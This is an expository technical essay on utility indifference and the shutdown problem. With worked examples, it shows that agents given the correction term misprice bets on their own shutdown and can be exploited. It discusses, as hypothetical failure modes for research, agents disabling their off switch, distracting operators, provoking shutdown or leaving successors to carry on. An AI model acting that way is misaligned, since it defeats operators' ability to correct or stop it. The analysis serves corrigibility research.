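# Bad bets on shutdown: why agents made indifferent to their off switch misprice it

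## The shutdown button, the correction term and what counts as a bet

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that lets its operators switch it off. This is hard when the agent can plan, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the agent pursuing it is off. A capable agent therefore has a reason to disable its shutdown button or talk its operators out of pressing it. Utility indifference, one proposed solution, leaves the agent's beliefs alone and adjusts its utility function, the score it assigns to outcomes, so that it expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then gains nothing by interfering with the button. The adjustment also changes how the agent handles risks that depend on the button, and people have argued about this side effect since the method first appeared.

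The best-known statement of the problem is in *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. They also want the agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair safety measures that break, and to keep its successors correctable. Elliott Thornley later reduced this to three requirements, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad would drop the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also argues that the published case for the problem's difficulty rests on assumptions that still need defending. Utility indifference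 aims at Thornley's stricter target, an agent with no stake in whether the button is pressed.

The agent's preference for shutting down after a press has to be part of its utility function, because a shutdown routine in its code would not be enough. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips, and that can rewrite its own code, will work out that the routine would lead to fewer paperclips and will remove it.

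### Expected utility and the three-step model

Expected utility theory ranks acts by a weighted average. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding about an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, which averages to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should carry it.

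Utilities have no natural zero. The walker can add the same constant to every outcome, or multiply every utility by the same positive number, without changing the ranking of acts. Adding a constant in only one state of the world can change the ranking if the walker's acts affect which state occurs. If 3 is added to both rainy outcomes, the umbrella still wins by one point (6.8 against 5.8), because the walker has no influence on the weather. But a walker who could make it rain would have 3 more points to gain by doing so. The state of a shutdown button is like weather that the agent can influence, and utility indifference works by finding the right amount to add to the outcomes in one of the button's states.

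In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes a first action, a1, makes an observation, o, and then takes a second action, a2. The observation shows whether the button has been pressed and may show other things. The agent has a probability distribution over observations for each first action, so its choice of first action can make a press more or less likely. *Press* denotes the event that someone or something presses the button, and p is the probability of that event, which we assume the agent estimates correctly. The agent plans backwards, first finding the second action with the highest utility for each combination of first action and observation. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, E[U; a1], given those second actions. The semicolon marks an expectation calculated on the supposition that the agent takes a1.

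The programmers bring two utility functions to this model. The normal utility function, UN, is their first attempt at writing down what the agent should pursue while nobody has pressed the button. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want the button. The shutdown utility function, US, rewards a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues simply assume that someone can specify US, and they say that the assumption is unrealistic: an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger bystanders if it let go of its machinery at once, while an orderly dismantling might keep parts of it running for days. Given both functions, the task is to combine them into a single utility function U that satisfies five demands:

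1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. In all other respects it maximises UN.

### Why joining the two functions fails

The obvious combination uses UN in worlds without a press and US in worlds with one. This can give the agent a reason to prevent the press, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it carries on undisturbed and 2 if it is shut down, and a press has probability 0.5. Carrying on as normal has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppose the agent can also distract its operators, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1 but reduces the utility of carrying on from 10 to 9. Distracting them has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent does it.

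Raising the reward for shutdown only reverses the incentive. If shutdown is worth 20, carrying on as normal is worth 15, but spending one unit to raise the probability of a press to 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues point out that this version may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers will press it.

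They prove that both failures are general. For any action that gives up utility to make a press less likely, there is a value of shutdown below which the joined agent prefers that action. For any action that gives up utility to make a press more likely, there is a value above which the agent prefers it. In the example, these thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. If the value of shutdown lies between them, the agent prefers neither of these two manipulations, but the size of the gap depends on how much utility they give up. As that amount shrinks, both thresholds approach 10, the utility the agent expects without a press.

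So the programmers could set the reward for shutdown equal to the utility the agent expects if the button is not pressed. They can calculate that figure in advance in a small model, but in practice they do not know it when they build the agent, and it changes afterwards. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Its expected utility under UN rises while the reward for shutdown stays the same, so it again has a reason to protect itself. The reward therefore has to be updated as the agent's expected utility changes.

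### The correction term

For this purpose Soares and colleagues add a correction term, f(a1), to the shutdown utility function. The combined function U equals UN if there is no press and US + f(a1) if there is one, where

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1].

The vertical bar stands for conditioning, so E[UN | no press; a1] is the average of UN over the observations that include no press, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The positive part of the correction is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, the normal utility it could otherwise have expected. The negative part is a penalty that cancels the utility it expects from US. In a model with more than three steps, the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations.

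The definition is not circular, because f depends only on the first action. What US will yield after a press does depend on the agent's second action, a2, which depends on U, which contains f. But by the time the agent chooses a2, f is a fixed number added to every option, so it cannot affect which option is best. After a press, the agent therefore does exactly what a maximiser of US would do, which satisfies the first of the five demands.

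What the agent maximises *before* the observation takes a few more lines to derive. Fix a first action a1 and let p be the probability of a press after it. The expectation of U splits into two branches, weighted by their probabilities:

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) · E[U | no press; a1] + p · E[U | press; a1].

Without a press U is just UN, so the first branch is worth E[UN | no press; a1]. In the second branch U is US plus a number that a1 has already settled, and the number can come out of the expectation:

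E[U | press; a1] = E[US | press; a1] + f(a1).

Substituting the definition of f(a1) gives

E[U | press; a1] = E[US | press; a1] + E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1].

The two US terms cancel:

E[U | press; a1] = E[UN | no press; a1].

Both branches now have the same value, and it no longer matters how the probabilities divide between them:

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) · E[UN | no press; a1] + p · E[UN | no press; a1] = E[UN | no press; a1].

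The corrected agent therefore ranks its first actions only by E[UN | no press; a1]. In the example with the distracted operators, carrying on as normal is now worth 10 with or without a press, since the correction raises the value of shutdown from 2 to 10. Distracting the operators is worth 9 either way, so the agent leaves them alone. It would do the same if shutdown had been worth 20 before the correction, which would then be −10. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent will not give up any UN, however little, just to change the probability of a press.

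The ranking no longer depends on US, which guides the agent only after a press, or on p, at least as a weight. A first action can still matter through its effect on UN in the worlds without a press, but the agent ignores how likely those worlds are. According to Soares and colleagues, until the corrected agent observes the button, it acts exactly like a maximiser of UN that believes there will be no press. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour effective disbelief. The agent's actual beliefs remain accurate, and it could still give p if asked for the probability of a press.

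The cancellation works only if both conditional expectations exist, so the agent must give some probability to a press and some to its absence. The expectations in f must also be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designer must compute the correction in the agent's model, or the penalty would not match what the agent expects from US. The derivation also covers only an agent that keeps maximising U. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt list further assumptions under which utility indifference yields an agent that follows shutdown instructions, in a weak sense that they define. These include that the human stays vigilant and that the agent remains able to obey no matter what it did at its first step, an ability the correction does not secure.

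This version of the method can be called *conditional indifference*, because the agent calculates the expected value of UN conditional on the button not being pressed. It could instead calculate what the expected value would be if something intervened to keep the button up, or if the agent had followed some fixed policy. These values can differ, and an agent that uses one of the alternatives can make different choices.

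### Armstrong's detonator

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report by Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, which Arbital credits as the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem. Armstrong imagines someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned on humanity. A sufficiently intelligent AI would deal with the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, disabling the detonator would only complicate its plan. Armstrong's forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, supposes that the AI has a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons if it ignores the human observer and a 2% chance if it also tries to take control of the observer. An indifferent AI therefore ignores the observer, and the explosives stay usable. To create the indifference, Armstrong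 picks a chance event that decides whether the explosives go off and groups together possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Each world with an explosion then gets a new utility, which is its old one minus the expected utility of the explosion worlds in its group, plus the expected utility of the others in the group. Armstrong had first tried a single adjustment across all worlds, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it. For example, there might be four equally likely worlds, of which two have no explosion and are worth 2 and 0, and two have an explosion and are worth 0 each. The single adjustment raises both explosion worlds to 1, which matches the average of the other two. If the AI then learns something that leaves only the world worth 2 and one explosion world, now worth 1, it is no longer indifferent. Grouping worlds by shared history prevents this,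 because an observation made before the event cannot rule out some worlds in a group and leave others.

Armstrong (2015) returned to the method five years later in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Some people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever push its button. Armstrong gives two reasons for changing its values instead: "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define, and planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable results. He also extends the method from one utility function to two. An agent that switches from a function u to a function v receives v, minus the expectation of v given the switch, plus the expectation of u given that the switch fails. With UN for u and US for v, the two expectations match the penalty and the bonus in f(a1), except that Armstrong conditions on whether a random event blocks the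 button's signal, while Soares and colleagues condition on the button itself.

### What counts as a bet

A bet against the press is an option that raises UN by a gain g if there is no press and lowers UN by a loss L if there is one. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse makes such a bet when it orders perishable stock that it can sell only if it stays in operation. Both g and L are in units of UN, so they already include any difference between the value of money and the value of what it buys.

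The yardstick for judging bets is an ordinary UN-maximiser, an agent that pursues UN in every world and has no correction term. It is no model of safety, since it has every reason to resist shutdown, but it does weigh pressed and unpressed worlds by their true probabilities. Let n be the UN it expects without a press if it declines the bet, and m the UN it expects with one. Declining is worth

(1 − p) · n + p · m,

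and accepting is worth

(1 − p) · (n + g) + p · (m − L).

Subtract the value of declining from the value of accepting, and n and m disappear. What remains is (1 − p)g − pL. The ordinary agent accepts when this is positive, that is, when

(1 − p)g > pL.

If the agent gains 1 when the button is not pressed and loses 9 when it is, it accepts the bet if the probability of a press, p, is below 0.1. At p = 0.05 the bet is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and at p = 0.2 it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The opposite bet resembles insurance. The agent gives up 1 if there is no press and receives 9 if there is, so it should accept when p is above 0.1.

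The subtraction works only if p, the probability of a press, is the same whether the agent accepts or declines the bet. A bet that meets this condition is a *pure bet*. If the agent can make the press depend on the outcome it cares about, the bet is *rigged*, and the simple rule no longer applies.

Bets can also measure how an agent treats the button without inspecting its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a bet by its stake, the total amount at issue, and its betting quotient, the share of the stake that the bettor stands to lose. For a bet against the press, the stake is g + L and the quotient is L/(g + L). Suppose an agent is offered pure bets with larger and larger losses until it stops accepting. At that point, g/(g + L) is the probability of a press implied by the agent's choices, its *as-if probability*, r. The encyclopedia records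 a long dispute over whether a person's betting quotients must match their degrees of belief. For the ordinary UN-maximiser they match exactly, because it is indifferent when (1 − p)g = pL, which gives r = g/(g + L) = p.

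## Why the agent accepts a bet against shutdown at any odds

An agent with the 2015 correction term accepts bets against the press however large the possible loss, whereas an ordinary UN-maximiser refuses them once the loss is too large given p. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), a forum post mainly about a proof that indifference and sensible betting conflict, illustrates this with an agent whose UN counts the paperclips that exist one year from now. The agent can place a bet on its own shutdown in a sealed container, which stays shut for 364 days, until long after someone has pressed the button or left it alone. A researcher then has one paperclip made if the button was not pressed, or a million destroyed if it was. Nothing in the container can affect the button, so this is a pure bet.

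Suppose that p is 0.5. Accepting the bet changes the expected number of paperclips by

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,999.5.

An ordinary UN-maximiser declines the bet, and would accept only if p, the probability of a press, were below 1 in 1,000,001. The corrected agent ranks its first actions by E[UN | no press; a1], which averages only over worlds without a press. Accepting adds one paperclip in each of those worlds, so the agent counts a gain of exactly 1, even at p = 0.999, where the expected loss is almost 999,000 paperclips.

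The size of the loss, L, makes no difference either, so the agent would accept even if the researcher were going to destroy a billion paperclips. Because L can grow without limit and the agent will still accept, its as-if probability, g/(g + L), is zero. For the same reason, the agent never buys insurance. It would not give up one paperclip in worlds without a press to save a million in worlds with a press.

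### Where the loss goes

The combined function U includes UN only if nobody presses the button. After a press, U equals US + f(a1), so the destroyed paperclips can lower U only if US counts them. Suppose one version of US ignores paperclips, another deducts a point for each one destroyed, and a safe shutdown otherwise scores 0 on both. Suppose also that the agent expects 3,000,000 paperclips if it declines the bet and nobody presses the button.

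| | Decline | Accept, US ignores paperclips | Accept, US counts the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected UN without a press (the bonus) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,001 | 3,000,001 |
| Expected US after a press | 0 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction term f (first row minus second) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,001 | 4,000,001 |
| Expected U after a press (US plus f) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,001 | 3,000,001 |

The bonus rises by one because the bet pays one paperclip when there is no press. If US registers the loss, the expected US falls by a million, but the correction term subtracts that expectation and therefore rises by a million. In general, if the bet lowers the expected US after a press from s to s − ℓ, the agent values the pressed worlds at

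(s − ℓ) + (n + g) − (s − ℓ) = n + g.

The correction cancels the loss ℓ, whatever its size, and gives the agent the gain g it would have had from winning. The agent therefore counts itself better off by g even when it loses the bet.

The cancellation affects only choices the agent makes before the press. Afterwards f is a fixed number, and an agent whose US counts paperclips will try to save them. If the researcher then lets it call off the bet, it will. But it would not have given up anything beforehand for the right to do so, because that right raises the expected US after a press and raises the penalty by the same amount.

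### A control case

The joined agent of the previous section, which has no correction term, also accepts the paperclip bet at any odds, so the bet alone does not show that the correction term is at fault. The joined agent uses UN without a press and US after one. In the simplest US that Soares and colleagues define, the agent receives one fixed score if its final action is a shutdown and a lower fixed score otherwise, regardless of the number of paperclips. Accepting the bet is therefore worth (1 − p) × 1 more than declining, which is positive whenever p is below 1.

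The joined agent makes this mistake because its programmers left paperclips out of US. They can fix it by having US deduct one point per paperclip. The bet then changes the joined agent's expected utility by (1 − p)g − pℓ, which is −499,999.5 at p = 0.5, so the agent declines. The same change does not fix the corrected agent, as the last column of the table shows. A bet can isolate the fault in the correction term only if it puts at risk something that US counts.

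Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machinery comes to a safe halt when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra time and computation. US may assign a very low value to outcomes where the machinery keeps running after a press. They prove that this low value has no effect on the choice. If one action is better than another by ε in expected UN without a press, and worse by δ in expected US after one, the corrected agent takes the first action, however small ε is and however large δ is.

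For instance, the extra work might lower UN by 1 unit, and runaway machinery might lower US by 1,000 units. The joined agent skips the work only if (1 − p) × 1 exceeds p × 1,000, which means p is below 1 in 1,001, whereas the corrected agent skips it at every p. Leaving out the safeguard is a bet that the button won't be pressed, even though nobody has offered the agent a wager. Ordinary planning involves many such choices, since almost any precaution against the consequences of a shutdown lowers UN if the shutdown never comes.

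Soares and colleagues argue that the agent must behave this way to act exactly as a UN-maximiser before the press, because a true UN-maximiser would take the extra ε however low its US value. That is correct for damage that doesn't affect UN. But the damage from the paperclip bet is a loss of UN, so an ordinary UN-maximiser declines it. "Acts as a UN-maximiser" can therefore describe two agents, one that weighs pressed worlds by their probability and one that gives them no weight. The correction term produces the second. Soares and colleagues say only that their agent meets the demand to maximise UN "for an appropriate interpretation". They also mention bad gambles in passing, writing that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with the machinery but still leads an agent to act as if it had incorrect beliefs.

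### By whose standard the bet is bad

The paperclip bet is good by the agent's own utility function, because it raises U by one whether or not the button is pressed. It is bad by the standard of expected UN, but that may be the wrong standard. Operators may not want the agent to plan for what happens after its shutdown, since an agent that cared how its goals fared afterwards might hide resources or leave a successor to carry on. A press is also evidence against UN, because people who press the button have usually found something wrong, and the mistake may lie in the goals they wrote down. If they have stopped trusting UN, losing a million paperclips may not matter to them.

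This objection supports an agent that leaves the pressed worlds alone, but the corrected agent gives those worlds no weight, so it will sacrifice anything in them for a trivial gain elsewhere. If the stakes are in dollars, it will risk a million of them to gain a cent, even though the money belongs to people who will still be there after the shutdown and may need it. The objection does not apply to the machinery example at all, because the damage there is measured in US, the utility function the programmers wrote for the pressed worlds. It does excuse bets that risk only things nobody wants once the agent is off. Paperclips may be among those things, which makes the paperclip example weaker than it looks.

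### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this behaviour as something a designer might want. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet against heads at any odds. The other has no such belief, but its reward is fixed at some constant whenever the coin lands heads. It accepts the same bets because a loss on heads cannot change its reward. If the coin is fair and a bet pays 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, the first agent expects to gain 1 and the second expects to gain 0.5, so both accept.

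They show that the match is exact. Let R be the reward that the agent would normally pursue, and Z the event that it should disregard. A policy, π, is a rule that tells the agent what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. An agent that disbelieves in Z takes its probabilities for complete histories, removes the share that belongs to Z, and scales the rest up so that they sum to one. In slightly simplified notation, it values a policy at

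D(π) = Σ R(h) · I(h) · P(h; π) / Σ I(h) · P(h; π),

where h runs over the complete histories, P(h; π) is the probability of a history under the policy, and I(h) is the probability that Z did not happen in it. This is the expected reward conditional on Z not happening. Now take an agent with accurate probabilities that receives a constant c if Z happens and R if it does not. If Z has probability q, this agent values the policy at

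V(π) = q · c + (1 − q) · D(π).

As long as q is below 1 and the same for every policy, only D(π) differs between policies, and it always counts in the same direction. The two agents therefore rank all policies alike. The ranking does not depend on c, so the designer does not need to know what reward would be reasonable in the worlds the agent disregards.

The result requires Z to be *unriggable*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke define as having the same probability under every policy, from any point in the agent's history onwards. The result fails in the previous section's example, where the agent could distract its operators. With shutdown worth a constant 2, the joined agent gave up a unit of utility to distract them and make a press less likely. An agent that was certain there would be no press would leave them alone, because distracting them would only lose it that unit. The constant matters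 again when Z is riggable, because the agent can choose how often it receives that constant.

The theorem also explains the control case. For an agent that will shut down after a press anyway, a US that ignores paperclips is a constant, so on pure bets in paperclips the joined agent acts as if a press were impossible. The corrected agent replaces the constant c with an amount that changes with the action and always equals D, so the probability drops out even if the agent can influence the event. The correction therefore keeps the agent from distracting its operators, but it also makes the agent act as if a press were impossible when bets are rigged, where conditioning on no press has further effects.

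A designer can put effective disbelief to good use, as Armstrong and O'Rourke show with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people entering and later sells drinks to those who wear them. Half of the attendees are too young to drink, and judging age by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of attendees at random and corrects any wrong wristband decision, and the robot loses 1 for each correction. Serving a drink earns 1 if the customer has a wristband and loses 1 otherwise. Left to maximise its total reward, the robot gives everyone a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.5 if it went by appearance.

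Suppose instead that the robot's reward is zero unless the human checks the attendee. The robot then acts as if the human checked everybody. If it gives a wristband to someone who looks too young, there is a two-thirds chance that the human takes it back and the robot loses 1, and a one-third chance that the robot sells a drink and gains 1, for an average of −1/3. If it withholds the wristband, it expects 0, because even when the person is old enough, the profit on the drink offsets the loss from the correction. So it withholds the wristband. The designer has made the robot disregard the 99% chance that the human doesn't check, and this works because it harms nothing the designer cares about. But the robot's reward doesn't depend on what happens with unchecked attendees, so it would accept any loss there in return for a small gain with the others.

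An agent that conditions on no press also changes its odds on everything that makes a press more or less likely. In an invented example, an audit of the agent fails with probability 0.2. The operators press the button with probability 0.9 if it fails and 0.1 if it passes, so the probability of a press, p, is 0.26. Given no press, the probability that the audit fails is only 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the audit passes and loses 30 if it fails. The bet is worth 0.8 − 6 = −5.2 to an ordinary UN-maximiser, but the corrected agent values it at about +0.16 and accepts. The terms of the bet do not mention the button, so an operator who had excluded only wagers on shutdown would not catch it.

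### What the agent believes

The agent makes these choices without any false beliefs. The forum post *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist* opens with a note that its phrases about an AI "believing" something false are shorthand for utility indifference.

Still, it may be hard to get the agent to reveal p, because a forecast with a reward attached is itself a bet. A common way to reward honest forecasts is a quadratic penalty, where the agent names a probability x for the press and loses x² units of UN if there is no press and (1 − x)² if there is one. An ordinary UN-maximiser does best by naming x = p. The corrected agent considers only the worlds without a press, where the penalty is x², so it names zero. To learn p, an operator has to read it from the agent's model of the world or ask when the answer doesn't affect UN.

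### Disbelief or indifference

Economists and philosophers have met the same difficulty with people. Since the 1930s, decision theorists have tried to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a case where this fails. A foreigner who needs to predict an election consults a local political expert. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but regards this as such a disaster that no payment would matter if it happened. The expert therefore bets nothing on the candidate, and the foreigner misjudges what the expert believes. The expert has *state-dependent utility*, which means that the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs.

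For the shutdown button, the problem fits into one equation. Suppose that after a press the agent values a unit of UN at k times what it is worth without one. It accepts a pure bet if (1 − p)g > p · k · L, and at the point where it stops accepting, the as-if probability r satisfies

r/(1 − r) = k · p/(1 − p).

We can infer r from the agent's bets, but not p and k separately. An agent that bets as if r = 1/3 may think that a press has probability 1/3 and care equally about both outcomes, or it may think that the probability is 1/2 and care half as much about what happens after a press. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general form of the argument. If one multiplies each state's probability by some positive factor and divides the utility in that state by the same factor, their product stays the same, and so does every choice.

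When r is zero, either p is zero, and the agent thinks the press impossible, or k is zero, and it doesn't care what happens after the press. Baccelli illustrates the difference with a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but if she dies, nothing will matter to him any more. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the best-known method of deriving probabilities from choices, would assign her death a probability of zero. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if a person gives it no probability, and *conatively null* if the person gives it some probability but doesn't care what happens in it. Both kinds produce the same preferences between bets. The press is conatively null for the corrected agent when it chooses its first action.

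According to Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The usual workaround is to assume that prizes have the same value in every state, which economists also describe as having no stake in the state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that ordinary choices cannot show whether this assumption holds. Utility indifference also gives an agent no stake in the button, but in a different sense. The corrected agent expects the same total utility with and without a press, yet an extra paperclip has no value to it in the pressed worlds. An ordinary UN-maximiser has much to lose from a press, but its bets reveal p because it values a paperclip equally in both states.

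The distinction matters to an operator who wants to rely on the agent's forecasts or to know what it will do after a press. For many other purposes it makes no difference. *Belief identification by proxy* notes that someone who only wants to predict choices can use any of the equivalent pairs. An operator who wants to know which wagers an agent will accept needs only r.

One way to separate the two explanations is to let the agent influence the event. A joined agent that receives a constant 2 after a press will give up some utility to distract its operators, while an agent that thinks a press impossible will give up none. Some decision theorists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only when the decision-maker has such influence. Baccelli disputes this for some rules of choice other than expected utility, but agrees that under expected utility, choices without influence leave beliefs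 unidentified. This test fails for the corrected agent, because its designers built it to give up nothing for a change in the probability of a press. Before the press, it therefore makes every choice that an agent that thinks a press impossible would make, including choices about the button. Baccelli's analysis also excludes null events, as well as utilities that depend on the whole act in addition to the state, because such utilities seem to lack a clear interpretation. The correction term is a utility of this kind, but its interpretation is clear enough, since after a press it gives the agent the utility that the same act would have earned without one.

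Another approach is to elicit preferences under stipulated probabilities. Baccelli presents a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler in which Mr Smith ranks lotteries over combined outcomes, such as having $50 after the operation has failed. He is given the chance of each outcome, so his own beliefs play no part in the ranking. If he still does not care how much money he has in the outcomes where his wife dies, her death is conatively null for him. Baccelli concedes that it is unclear what it means for a person to have preferences based on a probability they do not accept. The meaning is clearer for software if the agent's probabilities and utility function are separate parts, because programmers can set p to 0.9 in the agent's model and run its planner again. A UN-maximiser with a planted belief that nobody will press the button then declines the paperclip bet, while the corrected agent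 still accepts it.

The rerun shows that the corrected agent does not care about the pressed worlds, but it does not show what probability the agent gives them. Tsakas describes a method for measuring such probabilities, using the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery do not reveal how likely she thinks it is. Suppose he is in a drug trial with an even chance of receiving a placebo. Once it is settled whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug or the placebo. Tsakas asks her to choose bets on which he got, one set to apply if he recovers and another if he does not. These bets reveal her beliefs about the treatment in each case, and those beliefs can be combined with the known chance of a placebo to calculate how likely she thinks his recovery is.

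The audit could play the part of the drug trial for the shutdown button. Tsakas's procedure collects all the choices in advance, and in advance the corrected agent is indifferent between all bets that pay out only after a press. Once there has been a press, however, it cares about whatever US counts. Operators could therefore run two copies of the agent, press the button of one, and ask both how likely it is that the audit failed, with a reward for accuracy in US for the pressed copy and in UN for the other. In the example above, the pressed copy would answer 0.18/0.26, or about 0.692, and the other copy about 0.027. The overall probability of failure is known to be 0.2, so

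0.2 = p × 0.692 + (1 − p) × 0.027,

which gives p = 0.26. The measurement requires an actual press, a US that counts the reward, and two copies that have not yet seen the result of the audit.

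## How others can profit from the agent, and what limits its losses

To make money from the agent, an outsider needs to know only its as-if probability, r, because r determines the prices at which the agent will trade.

### The exchange rate between pressed and unpressed worlds

Resources in the pressed worlds and resources in the unpressed worlds are in effect two different goods, both measured in units of UN. The agent accepts a pure bet with gain g and loss L if (1 − r)g > rL, so it will give up to (1 − r)/r pressed-world units for one unpressed-world unit. That limit is one unit at r = 0.5 and nineteen at r = 0.05. The 2015 correction sets r = 0, which removes the limit.

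The same rate can be expressed as a price. Let a *claim* be a contract that pays its holder 1 unit if there is a press and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys a claim for c gains 1 − c if there is a press and loses c if there is not. The agent buys if r(1 − c) > (1 − r)c, which simplifies to r > c. By the same reasoning, it sells a claim at any price above r. So r is the agent's price for a claim, while an ordinary UN-maximiser's price is p.

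The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1937 that a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a claim that pays $1 if the event happens. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that these prices instead reveal the probability of each state multiplied by the value of an extra unit of money in it, with the results scaled to sum to one. Finance theorists call this a risk-neutral probability. In one of their examples, a share costs $20 today and will be worth $36 in a good state and $12 in a bad one, and the riskless interest rate is 8%. The good state's risk-neutral probability must then be 0.4, since 0.4 × $36 + 0.6 × $12 = $21.60, which is $20 plus interest. Investors may nevertheless all believe that the good state has a probability of 0.5, and give it less weight because an extra dollar matters less to them when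 they are doing well.

A gap between r and p is therefore not always a mistake, but the corrected agent is unusual because its gap never closes. According to Nau and McCardle, trade moves wealth in each state towards whoever gives that state more weight, until everyone's weights agree. An ordinary trader who sells claims on a press becomes poorer in the pressed worlds, so an extra unit there becomes more valuable to the trader, who raises the price and eventually stops selling. The corrected agent puts no value on an extra unit in the pressed worlds, however little it has there, so it keeps selling until it has nothing left in them to sell.

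### The largest expected loss

The definition of r also gives the size of the loss, by the standard of expected UN. Suppose first that r is below p. The agent sells claims that are worth p for as little as r, so it can lose up to p − r on each in expectation. The most it can gain from the sale is the price, r, which it keeps if there is no press. The largest expected loss per unit of possible gain is therefore

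(p − r)/r.

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.05, this is 0.45/0.05 = 9. In the corresponding bet, the agent wins 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 19 if it is, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.

If r is above p, the agent makes the opposite mistake and pays too much for protection. It buys claims worth p for as much as r, which loses it r − p on each. Its largest possible gain is 1 − r, the payment minus the price. The ratio is now

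(r − p)/(1 − r).

Arbital's article on Armstrong's method describes a design that can make this mistake. The design gives UN a fixed weight of 0.75 and US a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the real probability p of a press. If US counts resources as UN does, r is 0.25. When p is 0.01, this agent pays up to 0.25 for a claim worth 0.01. At that price, its expected loss is 0.24 and its possible gain is 0.75, a ratio of 0.32.

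The loss grows without limit as r approaches zero, as these figures for p = 0.5 show:

| As-if probability r | Largest loss accepted for a gain of 1 | Expected loss on that bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 99 |
| 0.0005 | 1,999 | 999 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

If a designer can keep r away from zero, the expected loss per unit of possible gain is therefore bounded for every p. At r = 0.25, that ratio is at most 3 when the agent underrates the press and at most one third when the agent overrates it. The corrected agent's ratio has no upper limit, but the agent can lose at most 1 on a single claim, so it would have to sell many claims to lose a large amount.

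### A profit without risk

An outsider can use this to make a riskless profit, which economists call *arbitrage*, without estimating p. Suppose ordinary traders will pay 0.3 for a claim. The outsider buys 1,000 claims from the corrected agent for 1 unit in total and sells 1,000 identical claims to the traders for 300. If nobody presses the button, no claim pays anything and the outsider keeps 299. If somebody does, the agent pays the outsider 1,000, and the outsider passes it on to the traders and still keeps 299.

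The money comes from what the agent loses when the off switch is pressed. The agent gains 1 if there is no press and loses 999 if there is one. If the probability of a press, p, is 0.3, the agent loses 299 in expectation. All of that goes to the middleman, and the traders break even. If p is 0.5, the agent loses 499 in expectation, and the extra 200 goes to the traders.

This can work even if the agent is rational. Nau and McCardle show that a market offers no arbitrage if and only if a single set of as-if probabilities fits the trades each participant will accept. A middleman can therefore profit from any two traders with different, definite prices. An ordinary UN-maximiser who sincerely put the probability of a press at 0.2 would also sell claims to the middleman at a little over 0.2, and the middleman would make almost 0.1 on each. But an ordinary agent might take the traders' price as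 evidence and raise its own. The corrected agent may already agree with the traders that p is 0.3, and no evidence about the button will change its price.

### Expected, near-certain and guaranteed losses

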